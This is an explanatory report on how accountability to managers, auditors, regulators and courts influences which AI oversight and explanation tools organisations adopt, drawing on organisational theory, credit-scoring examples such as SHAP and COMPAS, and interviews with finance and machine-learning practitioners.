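# How accountability to managers and regulators shapes which AI oversight tools get adopted

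## The tools, the people who use them and the people they answer to

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail and which patient a doctor sees first. An oversight tool is any method for understanding, testing or monitoring such a system so that people can correct it. It may be as simple as a table of error rates, or it may be software that runs alongside the system and explains every output. Researchers have produced far more of these tools than organisations use.

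An organisation may adopt a tool because it helps engineers find faults they would otherwise miss. It may also adopt one because somebody on the staff will have to answer for the system to a manager, an auditor, a regulator or a judge, and needs something to show them. Often both reasons favour the same tool, but a document that satisfies a regulator may be useless to an engineer looking for a bug.

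### Interpretable models and explained black boxes

A traditional credit scorecard gives an applicant points for each item in the credit record, adds them up and compares the total with a cutoff. Anyone with the scorecard can check the result by hand. It is an interpretable model, which means it is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Many lenders now prefer models that combine hundreds of small decision trees, which nobody can follow by hand. A lender using such a model needs a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a complex model's output that a separate method produces afterward.

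The best-known case for avoiding the second arrangement is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, the explanation could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and its reader does not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that matched every output could misstate how the model reached them, since two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal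 history correlate with race in the data, so the simple model could have picked up race even if COMPAS ignored it.

Rudin's main evidence that courts gain little from the complexity also comes from COMPAS. It needs more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all defendants have at least one error in their file. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules from data on Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On that county's data, the list and COMPAS have similar false positive and false negative rates.

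In 2018 Rudin called it a myth that complex models are generally more accurate, and has since defined the limits of that claim more carefully. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, separates noisy problems from the rest. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict repayment perfectly, and many different models end up about equally good. Some of them are likely to be simple. Recognising a chair in a photograph is not noisy in this way, because the right answer is fixed. Rudin grants that very complex neural networks dominate on problems of that kind, above all in vision and language. Credit scoring is a noisy problem, and Bruce Hoadley, who designed scores at the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, reported in 2001 that a large scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

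Recent benchmarks are mostly consistent with this, but they also show some drawbacks that Rudin plays down. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents a predictor that scores each case with an explicit linear rule. Over 386 evaluations, it trailed a leading black-box model for tabular data by 1.1 percentage points. The predictor is only partly transparent, because a black-box model chooses which past cases to fit the rule to, and the rule's coefficients do not explain that choice. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and finds that those that search hardest for a small model take much longer to train. It finds no stable ranking of the methods on classification tasks, which include predicting who is likely to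 default, so a team cannot know in advance which method to try.

So for lending, accuracy is a weak reason to choose a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin gives other reasons for doing so. A company can charge for a secret score more easily than for three rules on a card, and many organisations have no analyst who knows how to build a good simple model. The law may contribute too. As Rudin reads the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, it requires an explanation without making clear that the explanation must be faithful to the model, so a post-hoc method can easily comply. Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs as well, or, more mildly, that anyone introducing a black box should have to report how accurate the interpretable methods were. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024)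 goes further and suggests that policy-makers could require interpretable models by default in many high-stakes decisions. Rudin's proposed ban would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would need a definition of interpretability and Rudin insists that no single definition holds across fields.

### One explanation, worked through

The most common post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a share of the output. The two usual methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a small linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case and uses its coefficients as the attributions. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the rule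 with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is a weighted average of how much profit rises when that person joins each possible group of colleagues. In a credit model, the inputs correspond to the employees and the predicted risk to the profit.

Suppose a bank's model uses two facts about an applicant, missed payments and a low income. Before anyone looks at the record, the best guess is the average predicted risk of default, 0.20. The prediction is 0.30 with only the missed payments known, 0.26 with only the low income known, and 0.44 with both known, and the bank refuses the loan. The task is to divide the 0.24 increase between the two facts, but how much each one adds depends on which comes first.

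| Order in which the facts become known | Missed payments add | Low income adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, then income | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.44 − 0.30 = 0.14 |
| Income, then missed payments | 0.44 − 0.26 = 0.18 | 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06 |
| Average (the Shapley share) | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The shares sum to 0.24, as they must. Each fact adds more when it comes second, because in this model the combination is worse than its parts, and averaging splits that extra risk evenly. For d inputs the general formula is

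φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out input i. With two inputs both weights are one half, which gives the table. With twenty inputs there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so in practice the software estimates the shares or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model.

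The model has learned that low income and default go together, but both may result from something the bank never recorded, such as insecure work. A raise would therefore not necessarily cut this applicant's risk of default by 0.10, the share attributed to income. If the bank ignored income, the prediction would fall by 0.14, from 0.44 to 0.30, rather than by 0.10.

The shares also depend on choices that are not visible in the finished numbers, such as how the analyst fills in an input treated as "unknown". The analyst can use values from applicants in general, or only from applicants who resemble this one in the respects already known. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two methods can give very different answers. In a model of mortality that did not use body mass index, the resemblance method still gave body mass index a share of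 the credit, because it correlates with waist size and other inputs that the model did use. The general-population method avoids this, but it runs the model on combinations of values that no real person has. The paper recommends the general-population method for refused borrowers, who want to know about the bank's model, and the resemblance method for scientists who want to learn about the world.

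A lender explaining a refusal also has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a refused applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Against a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency was the leading reason for the low score. When the same applicant, scored by the same model, was compared with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories, the leading reason became the use of credit. The official interpretations of Regulation B, the US rule on explaining credit refusals, describe more than one acceptable comparison, so a lender has some freedom over which reason ranks first.

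Some critics think the problem is more fundamental than these choices. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can rank an input that is irrelevant to a prediction above one that is relevant. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that fixing the mathematical problems introduces further complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. That would require knowing which inputs cause which others, and for most applications nobody knows this. The method does reliably give a lender a ranked list of inputs for any model and any applicant, whether or not the list is much use to the person refused.

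### Who answers to whom

Accountability means that a person or organisation (the actor) has to explain and justify its conduct to another (the forum), which can question and judge it, and that the actor may face consequences. This definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union whose terms also fit companies well. The consequences may be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a damaged career, and they may be rewards. Someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing agency and parliament acts. Publishing information is not enough to meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to read it, ask about it or act on it.

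In a company, a plainer word for the forum is "reviewer". A bank team that builds a credit model has several reviewers. Inside the bank, they include the manager who decides on promotions and budgets, the executives above that manager, and the bank's own checkers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) found that in financial firms every model had to pass an internal audit, with review by risk and legal staff, before use. The outside reviewers are auditors, regulators, courts and, if the team sells its model, the customers who buy it. A refused applicant can also ask for reasons, but usually has to go through a regulator or a court to make the bank face consequences for a bad answer.

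These reviewers want different things. A validator may want proof that small changes in the inputs do not change the score much, while a judge wants to know why a particular person was refused. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Its counterpart, the problem of many hands, arises when so many people contributed to a decision that a reviewer cannot tell whom to question. In lending, one firm may have supplied the data, another may have supplied the software, and a credit committee may have set the cutoff.

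People are held accountable after they act, but Bovens observes that they anticipate a bad judgement and adjust their conduct to avoid it. If reviewers influence which oversight tools developers choose, much of that influence probably comes from developers anticipating reviewers' questions and picking a tool that provides answers.

### What counts as adopting a tool

If most firms in a survey "use" an explanation tool, they may do so to very different degrees. At the first degree, somebody has tried the tool. At the second, the team runs it routinely on every model. At the third, the results go to a reviewer. At the fourth, the results can change a decision, so a bad result can stop a launch, send a model back for repair or reverse a refusal. A tool may skip a degree, as when an engineer uses it to fix a fault that no reviewer hears about.

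Letters to refused borrowers show how a tool can reach the third degree and go no further. US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. According to Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, many lenders comply by running SHAP or LIME and listing the inputs with the highest scores. Lenders calculate these scores after the refusal, and the scores don't change the decision. The listed reasons could still help the borrower get approved next time. Cheon and colleagues tested this on public lending data, with up to four reasons for each refusal. For a simple model of home-equity loans, 77.3% of the SHAP explanations listed no input that the applicant could change, on its own, to get approved.

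That figure makes the method look somewhat worse than it is. For 22.2% of the refused applicants, no possible change would have led to approval, and another 36.8% needed to change two or more things at once, so there was no single input to list. Of the 41.0% who could have succeeded with one change, a little over half received an explanation that included it. The results also varied considerably between datasets, and the letters were simulated. A real letter can also, for example, alert a borrower to an error in the credit file, and correcting the file might reverse the refusal. A letter is an explanation for show when it exists only to satisfy a reviewer and does not help anyone understand, contest or correct the decision.

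### Tools for checking what AI models aim at

Companies that develop large AI models, usually called AI labs, face a harder version of the same task. They need to know whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend, and oversight tools that help them find out are called alignment tools. Labs can't use Rudin's remedy, because nobody can write a scorecard that does what a large language model does. One alignment tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to detect a property such as a harmful request. Another is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or a second model check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Labs describe their tests, the risks they found and their safeguards in a system card, a report they publish with the model.

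### Reviewers, usefulness and cost

A bank might run SHAP on every credit model it owns because its regulator expects something of the kind, or because the software is free, works on almost any model and helps engineers with debugging, which is the use that Bhatt and colleagues found most often. Both cases would look the same in a survey of adoption. To tell how much of the adoption of oversight tools is due to reviewers and how much to usefulness and cost, we need cases where the two explanations would lead to different results, such as a new rule that takes effect while the software stays the same, or a useful tool that no reviewer has asked for.

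## What theories of organisations predict about the choice of tools

Since the 1970s, sociologists and economists have asked why organisations keep procedures that seem to do little for the work. Their theories, most of which were developed without AI in mind, describe situations in which satisfying a reviewer and doing the work well require different choices.

### Procedures that win trust

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, doubted that the need to coordinate complicated work, the usual explanation, could fully explain why companies set up testing departments and review procedures. Earlier researchers had found that staff often broke the rules, many decisions had no effect, and inspections were too vague to control much. Yet organisations kept adding offices, policies and programmes.

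Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations adopt procedures to gain legitimacy. People come to take certain procedures for granted as the rational way to pursue a goal. An organisation that adopts them attracts money and support more easily and is less open to accusations of negligence, whether or not the procedures work. In one of their examples, econometric forecasts help justify a company's plans to investors and customers even though "no one may read, understand, or believe them", and if a plan fails, the manager can point to the forecasts as proof of prudence. An explanation report attached to every credit model could serve a bank in the same way.

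A procedure adopted for this reason can get in the way of the work, because general rules often fit particular cases badly. Checking closely whether it works is also risky, because the check may show that it doesn't. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations therefore resort to decoupling, keeping the procedure on paper while the work it should govern goes on unchanged. In their account, hospitals define their job as treating patients and try to ignore information about cure rates, and schools play down measures of what pupils achieve. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies often accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because doing so is more comfortable for both sides than inspection. This need not be fraud, since staff who believe in the organisation often make things work informally.

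The theory applies least where outsiders can easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is much harder for them to show that a high school graduate is defective. Similarly, outsiders can spot a fraud detector that lets through obvious fraud more easily than they can check a claim that a hiring model is fair. Meyer and Rowan add that organisations can change how easily outsiders judge them. American schools once provided specific training and were accountable for its efficiency, but later moved to loosely defined services that outsiders judge by certificates.

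Meyer and Rowan's article has no data of its own, and its argument can be made to fit any case, because one can say that an organisation adopted a procedure for efficiency if it works and for legitimacy if it doesn't. They did propose tests, such as whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections. Their account also makes decoupling look like a decision by the whole organisation. Kellogg, a management researcher at MIT, studied surgical trainees at two US hospitals after a new rule cut their working week from the traditional 100–120 hours to 80. In cases like this, top managers may support a change that others in the organisation block. So when a company buys an oversight tool that nobody uses, the buyers may still have intended it to be used.

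### Audits and fixed rules

Under decoupling, outside review leaves the work unchanged, but *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) describes reviews that change it. Power traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, which don't match what auditors can do. Organisations defined their performance in formal terms so that auditors could check it, and in doing so they adopted the audit's values, often with harmful, unintended results. An AI testing team under this kind of pressure might replace open-ended searches for odd behaviour with pass-or-fail tests.

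Power treats auditing as an idea that organisations take up, rather than as one defined practice. This lets the theory cover medical and quality audits as well as financial ones, but it also makes the theory hard to define precisely. Critics asked how the effects of auditing last and change. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers with a later model, taken from *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021). The model concerns the audit trail, the records that let someone retrace a piece of work. People who produce these records every day come to see them as part of doing the job properly, so they keep the practice going even when they dislike it. The same article concedes that auditing can add value. For example, a test record written for an auditor may also let a second engineer repeat the test.

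Power's theory does not fully explain why reviewers so often want a number. In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter (1995) argues that officials do not need a formula when everyone accepts their judgement, but turn to strict quantification under outside pressure, above all where elites are weak, trust is scarce and people suspect private negotiation. Most people assume instead that officials borrow the practice from science.

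Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had to assess proposals for dams, canals and harbours. According to the chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, early in the twentieth century the public usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so the Corps had little need for standard methods. Around 1940, utility companies and railroads began to attack the figures, and the dispute centred on how they were calculated. The analysis was supposed to give public evidence that the government chose projects fairly. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, adds that engineers were practising cost-benefit analysis before economists took it up, which fits the view that the demand came from politics rather than scholarship.

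The rules did not keep politics out of the calculations. Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) notes that a project needed a ratio of benefits to costs above 1.0, but that people fought over what to count as a benefit and the assessments shifted with political pressure. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* likewise describes the Corps as protecting its reputation for impartiality while respecting the habits of Congress. Porter's argument therefore gives a reason to expect that distrusted organisations will choose fixed calculations, but not that the calculations will constrain them. A lender that can choose the comparison group behind a SHAP score has the same kind of freedom as an engineer who can choose which benefits to count.

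### When courts accept a company's own procedures

Reviewers may also learn from the organisations they review. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination in the United States but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Companies created equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal evaluations, although no statute explicitly required them. *The endogeneity of legal regulation*, an article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues, describes how professionals recommended these procedures, companies adopted them to cut costs and signal compliance, and courts then revised their idea of fairness to include them. "Endogeneity" here means that part of the law's content comes from the organisations it regulates.

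In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge mentioned the employer's procedures, treated them as relevant, or deferred to them. A judge who deferred inferred from the existence of a procedure that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the procedure worked. Deference increased over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiffs lacked clout and when the judge had to rule on something unobservable, such as an employer's intent.

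*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge deferred. The difference was larger in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to be more favourable to employees. It is less certain that deference caused the wins, since a judge who has already decided for the employer may cite a grievance procedure to make the opinion easier to write.

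The same article reviews evidence that some of these structures work. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes for minority staff did little to improve the position of women and minorities. Agreements with the federal office that oversees government contractors did increase the number of women and minorities in management. Those agreements set goals and timetables for hiring and promotion, and the company had to answer for meeting them. On an organisation chart, a diversity office that has to meet such goals may look the same as one that does not. This evidence is the most useful objection to a purely cynical reading of Edelman, because it shows that a formal commitment can have real force when somebody will later check a result that the company cannot produce on paper alone.

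### Ten hours, two tasks

Economists reach similar conclusions without appealing to legitimacy. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. In their leading example, if schools pay teachers according to test scores, teachers may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

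In their basic model, people will work up to some limit for a fixed wage and do not mind how they divide their time between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The result is worth nothing if the unmeasured task is not done. Under these assumptions, the best contract includes no bonus for the measured task.

Suppose an AI testing team has ten hours to divide between investigating a model and writing a report. The reviewer reads the report but cannot see the investigation. Let the value of the work to the company be √(i × (r + 2)), where i is hours of investigation and r is hours of writing. The investigation has some value even without a report, but the report is worthless without an investigation. The best division is six hours of investigation and four of writing, which gives a value of √(6 × 6) = 6. A team on a fixed wage is willing to divide its time this way if the manager asks.

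Now the reviewer starts to reward good reports or, equivalently, to punish poor ones. The team gains something and loses nothing by moving an hour from the investigation to the report. Any reward, however small, therefore leads the team to move all ten hours, and the value falls to √(0 × 12) = 0. If the reward is large enough to make the team work overtime, the team spends those hours on the report too.

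A result this sharp depends on the team not caring how it spends its time. Suppose instead that its members like investigating, but enjoy each further hour less. After i hours of investigation, their satisfaction from another hour is 1 − i/10, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 after ten hours. They now move time to the report only until the satisfaction from another hour of investigation equals the reward for an hour of writing.

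| Reward per hour of report | Hours investigating | Hours on the report | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In this version a moderate reward helps, because without it these investigators would never write anything down. Only a strong reward ruins the investigation.

It also matters whether the two tasks compete. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general model, the best reward for the measured task has the same sign as

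B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is the rate at which further effort on the unmeasured task becomes more costly, and C₁₂ is the amount by which work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other. C₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete for the same hours, which lowers the best reward, and negative when one task makes the other easier, which raises it. Rewarding a report is therefore a good idea if it demands figures that only a real investigation can supply, but not if someone can write it from a template.

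An employer can respond to the problem by dropping the bonus. A regulator has less room to do this, because it has to judge the company on something, and the report may be all it sees. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to somebody else. A company could keep its investigators separate from the staff who write for regulators. The evidence they cite is indirect and comes from ordinary commerce. For instance, electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure.

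### What a regulator should ask to see

The theories discussed so far take the reviewer's demands as given. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask what a regulator ought to demand when a lender's model is too complex to examine in full. The regulator can either require a simple model that it understands completely or allow a complex model and impose conditions on a simple explanation of it. In their formal analysis, the explanation is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen variables. The regulator sets the coefficients, and the lender can choose any model that produces them.

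Let f be the prediction rule the lender would most like to use and f* the rule the regulator would choose. Let x be the variables in the explanation and z the variables that a simple model may use. The regulator does better with the complex model if and only if

min over β of E[(f − f* − x′β)²] < min over γ of E[(f* − z′γ)²].

A ban on complex models makes sense when the part of the regulator and lender's disagreement that the explanation fails to capture is larger than the part of the regulator's ideal rule that a simple model fails to capture. This can happen when the two disagree a great deal in ways that are hard to describe, or when a simple model comes close to the ideal rule. If they differ only about which group of people matters most, and agree on how to predict for each person, the regulator has no reason to restrict the model.

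The inequality also shows which explanation the regulator should ask for. Suppose a home-equity credit line is a good sign in a healthy economy and a bad sign in a recession, and the regulator worries about recessions. An explanation based on past defaults may summarise the model well, but it gives the regulator no control over how the lender treats credit lines. The regulator should choose the variables that best predict its disagreement with the lender, even if they explain little of the model's average behaviour. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explanation. They class SHAP as a tool that summarises a model's main drivers, and argue that summaries of average behaviour are generally inefficient for oversight.

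They tested the idea on about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables each, and each explanation used five variables. The regulator wanted smaller differences between minority and other applicants. The approval gap below is the difference between these groups' approval rates when the lender accepts everyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%.

| Lender's model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error (mean squared) |
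|---|---|---|
| Complex, no conditions | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted explanation almost closed the gap, and the model still predicted better than the simple model. In a second test, where the regulator worried about losses in a recession, the two kinds of explanation performed almost equally well because similar variables predicted default in general and in a recession.

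The comparison puts simple models at a disadvantage. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the best complex model, so most of the simple model's extra error came from having only five variables. A carefully optimised scorecard of the kind Rudin recommends might lose much less accuracy. The regulator in the theoretical model also has advantages that real regulators lack. It knows the distribution of the data and exactly which rule it would prefer, and it receives an accurate explanation whose settings the lender cannot adjust.

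### Five predictions

Together these theories yield four predictions about how accountability affects the choice of oversight tools, and an older view of organisations supplies a rival.

Prediction 1 is that organisations choose tools to suit the reviewer who can impose consequences, more than to suit the people the system affects. This follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom, since people put effort into what is rewarded, and from Meyer and Rowan, since organisations adopt the standards of the outsiders who support them. The prediction would be wrong if organisations with very different reviewers chose the same tools, or if lenders regularly paid for explanations that helped refused applicants and that no reviewer had asked for. A later section covers psychological experiments that test the same mechanism in people who expect to justify a decision.

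Porter and Power both lead to prediction 2, that organisations prefer tools that produce a repeatable number or document to tools that need expert judgement. Porter's history suggests that this preference should be strongest in organisations whose own judgement nobody trusts. If teams that face no outside challenge preferred standard scores just as strongly, accountability would not be the reason. Blattner and colleagues' result suggests that a lender that mainly wanted to inform its regulator would use a different explanation for each of the regulator's concerns, so widespread use of such targeted explanations would count against the prediction.

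Prediction 3, on decoupling, is that a tool adopted to satisfy a reviewer who cannot check its substance will exist on paper but will not change decisions. Meyer and Rowan make the main argument for this, and the courts Edelman studied show how a reviewer can come to accept the paperwork as proof. In terms of the degrees of adoption, such a tool reaches the reviewer but never stops a launch or reverses a refusal. It would count against the prediction if tools changed decisions as often when reviewers see only documents as when they can rerun the tests. The contractor agreements with goals and timetables are consistent with the prediction because the government could check the result.

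Prediction 4, on costly knowledge, is that organisations avoid tools that find faults, or keep the results private, where findings create legal exposure and nobody enforces a duty to look. It combines Meyer and Rowan's claim that organisations try to minimise inspection with the risk of being sued. In the ten-hour example, an expected legal cost of 0.8 for each hour of investigation would move eight hours to the report, just as a reward of 0.8 for the report does. Edelman's work complicates this prediction, because courts reward companies for having procedures. The two ideas are compatible if companies favour procedures that display effort but find few faults. Prediction 4 would fail if companies at high risk of lawsuits published serious faults that they had no enforced duty to look for. New York City's law on auditing hiring software, discussed below, is a natural place to test it.

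Prediction 5, the rival view, is that tools spread if they are cheap or help build the product, regardless of what reviewers ask for. This is the older view that Meyer and Rowan set out to supplement, and they accept that efficiency often decides success where outsiders can easily judge the product. Predictions 2 and 5 often lead to the same forecast, since a free software package that prints a ranked list is both cheap and standard. They differ when a useful, free tool sits unused until a regulator asks for it, or when companies pay for a tool that their engineers find useless. Either case would count against prediction 5. If use of a tool grew at the same rate in firms covered by a new rule and in similar firms that were not, that would support prediction 5.

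## What builders and users of explanation tools say in interviews

Since 2020, several research teams have interviewed engineers, managers and advisers about why they use explanation tools and for whom. The samples are small, and people don't always know or admit their reasons, but the interviews record motives that don't show up in a count of users.

### Tools that stay with the engineers

In the largest of these studies, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people in some thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, a start-up that sells such tools, led these interviews and asked what was going wrong in the data scientists' work and whether explanations would help. The other thirty or so came from about twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit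 that promotes good practice. The researchers asked this group which explanations they had used, who saw the explanations and how their organisation decided when to use them.

Most of the data scientists without tools were struggling to find out why their models performed badly. One had a model with 60 inputs and suspected that five might do just as well. Some also needed explanations for internal auditors or to answer customers' complaints.

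In the organisations that already used explanations, engineers were the main audience. In five of the paper's eight examples, the explanations went to engineers. In the other three they went to loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators, and in none did they go to a borrower or a patient. The eight are a selection, but the interviews as a whole followed the same pattern. One company, which explained credit models for financial institutions, had risk analysts use Shapley values before launch to check that the model relied on the same facts as a person would. The company hoped to show borrowers these explanations eventually.

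Demand also came from executives, who wanted the organisation to live up to its published AI principles. One research scientist said that "higher-ups" had strongly advised and marketed explainability, and Bhatt and colleagues add that it sometimes became a checkbox. They don't report how often this happened, or whether engineers in those organisations still found the tools useful.

All this describes the field before 2020. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that practitioners increasingly customise SHAP and LIME for the people who will read the results, so engineers may no longer be the main audience.

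### Winning over the risk officer

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, including banks, healthcare firms and social media companies. The interviews covered when and why practitioners needed to interpret models, and who else was involved. Many of the model builders said that persuading other people to trust a model often took precedence over understanding it themselves.

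A data engineer at a large bank described having to convince the model risk officer, who judges whether the bank can safely rely on a model, that the team's model was necessary and would not introduce bias. Involving compliance staff early, when the team chose the model's inputs, made this easier. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors together wrote a "white paper" explaining each input and why it was legally safe to use.

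A principal data scientist in finance said the team always needed internal audit's trust first. The team gave legal, compliance and fair-lending staff plots they could show their own superiors. As those groups grew more comfortable, the data scientists gained more freedom to choose models and faced less monitoring. Of everything in the interviews, this comes closest to prediction 1, because the team tailored its explanations to reviewers who could loosen these limits.

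These explanations may still have been useful, since a compliance officer who helps choose the inputs may spot a discriminatory one before anybody builds the model. But a few people suggested to Hong and colleagues that including an explanation could matter more than its content, because its presence signalled "due diligence", which others found comforting.

Builders also adapted explanations for people with no formal power to review their work. Doctors told one healthcare team that they always looked at the same five things, so the model's explanation had to cover those five, and a list of the ten most influential inputs did not help. At banks, sales representatives were often more eager than the customer to know why the model had refused a loan, because they wanted to turn refusals into approvals. Doctors can ignore a model they distrust, and sales teams can complain about it to managers,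 so both can put pressure on builders in ways that patients and borrowers usually can't.

Later interviews in other industries found a similar gap. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Most worked for suppliers of AI systems or in the car industry. Four said that explainability was a legal requirement in their current work, while others mentioned clients, ethics, risk or their own need to understand the model. The practitioners might use SHAP or LIME for technical and legal colleagues, but they had no standard method for end users. Ten of the 14 found it hard to explain a model to anyone without technical training.

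For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed ten people in industry and five university researchers between December 2023 and September 2024. They asked why and how the participants explain models that process text, such as those that detect hate speech or match CVs to jobs, and how satisfied they were. Thirteen of the 15 gave a motive that the paper classes as justification, which usually meant winning the trust of users or clients. Only one of the listed motives mentions compliance with regulations.

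Eight of the 15 interviewees used SHAP and seven used LIME, but 11 of the 15 said their explanation methods did not meet their goals. People may keep using tools they find inadequate because a client wants to see some explanation, or because the software is free and the alternatives are worse.

### Twenty finance professionals

The most detailed recent evidence comes from finance. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed twenty people between April and November 2025. Ten worked at banks, two at development banks, five at AI vendors, two at consultancies and one at an issuer of electronic money. Most of the institutions were European. The paper's summary includes regulators among the participants, but the full list has only two people with an internal checking role and nobody from a supervisory authority.

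Each participant ranked five considerations in deploying AI (accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed) and then explained the order. The researchers used the rankings only to start a conversation and did no statistics on them. That was wise, because people sometimes rank a consideration low when somebody else has already taken care of it, so similar views could produce opposite rankings. P2, a project manager, put compliance first and called it a given. P1, a project manager at the same bank, put it last because the prototype already limited the information it provided. P8, at another bank, described accuracy as a solved problem because the models the bank was allowed to use were so stable.

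Evite and colleagues conclude from the reasons people gave that accuracy and compliance are preconditions. P11, who certifies AI systems, said that a system without explainability would not get approval. P10, a manager at an AI vendor, said that explainability was mostly for the regulator. P7 and P8, who manage projects at the same bank, reported that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black boxes such as neural networks in decision-making. A bank whose project managers believe this is unlikely to propose such a model, whatever the rules require. The two preconditions overlap because, as P14 pointed out, a financial institution is liable if it gives its regulator false data.

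A system that meets both preconditions may still go unused if the staff can't understand it. P6, a developer, built a credit model that used unusual data, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app or used cash machines. P6 showed the business team SHAP plots, but the team was used to regression coefficients and did not understand them. So P6 grouped the inputs by hand according to whether their effect was linear, inverse or complex, which matched how the team already thought. The bank went ahead with the model, and P6 said its credit card base grew by 40%.

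Other participants wanted to automate this translation. P10 described using large language models to put Shapley values into plainer words. P16, who runs an AI vendor, warned that a language model's explanation may have little to do with the input, and called for constant manual checks. A fluent but wrong explanation is especially dangerous here because it satisfies the demand for explanations that are easy to understand, and a reviewer without technical training cannot notice the error.

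Cost and speed mostly limited which tools were practical. P4 said counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to a case that would alter the decision, need a lot of computation if the model is big. P2's bank used AI on a smaller scale and had no major costs from running explanations. During development, P2 was happy to start a calculation in the evening and read the result in the morning. Staff who deal with customers or cases need results sooner. P1 thought nobody would use a tool that took an hour, and P14 said investigators of financial crime have to clear a case within one to three days.

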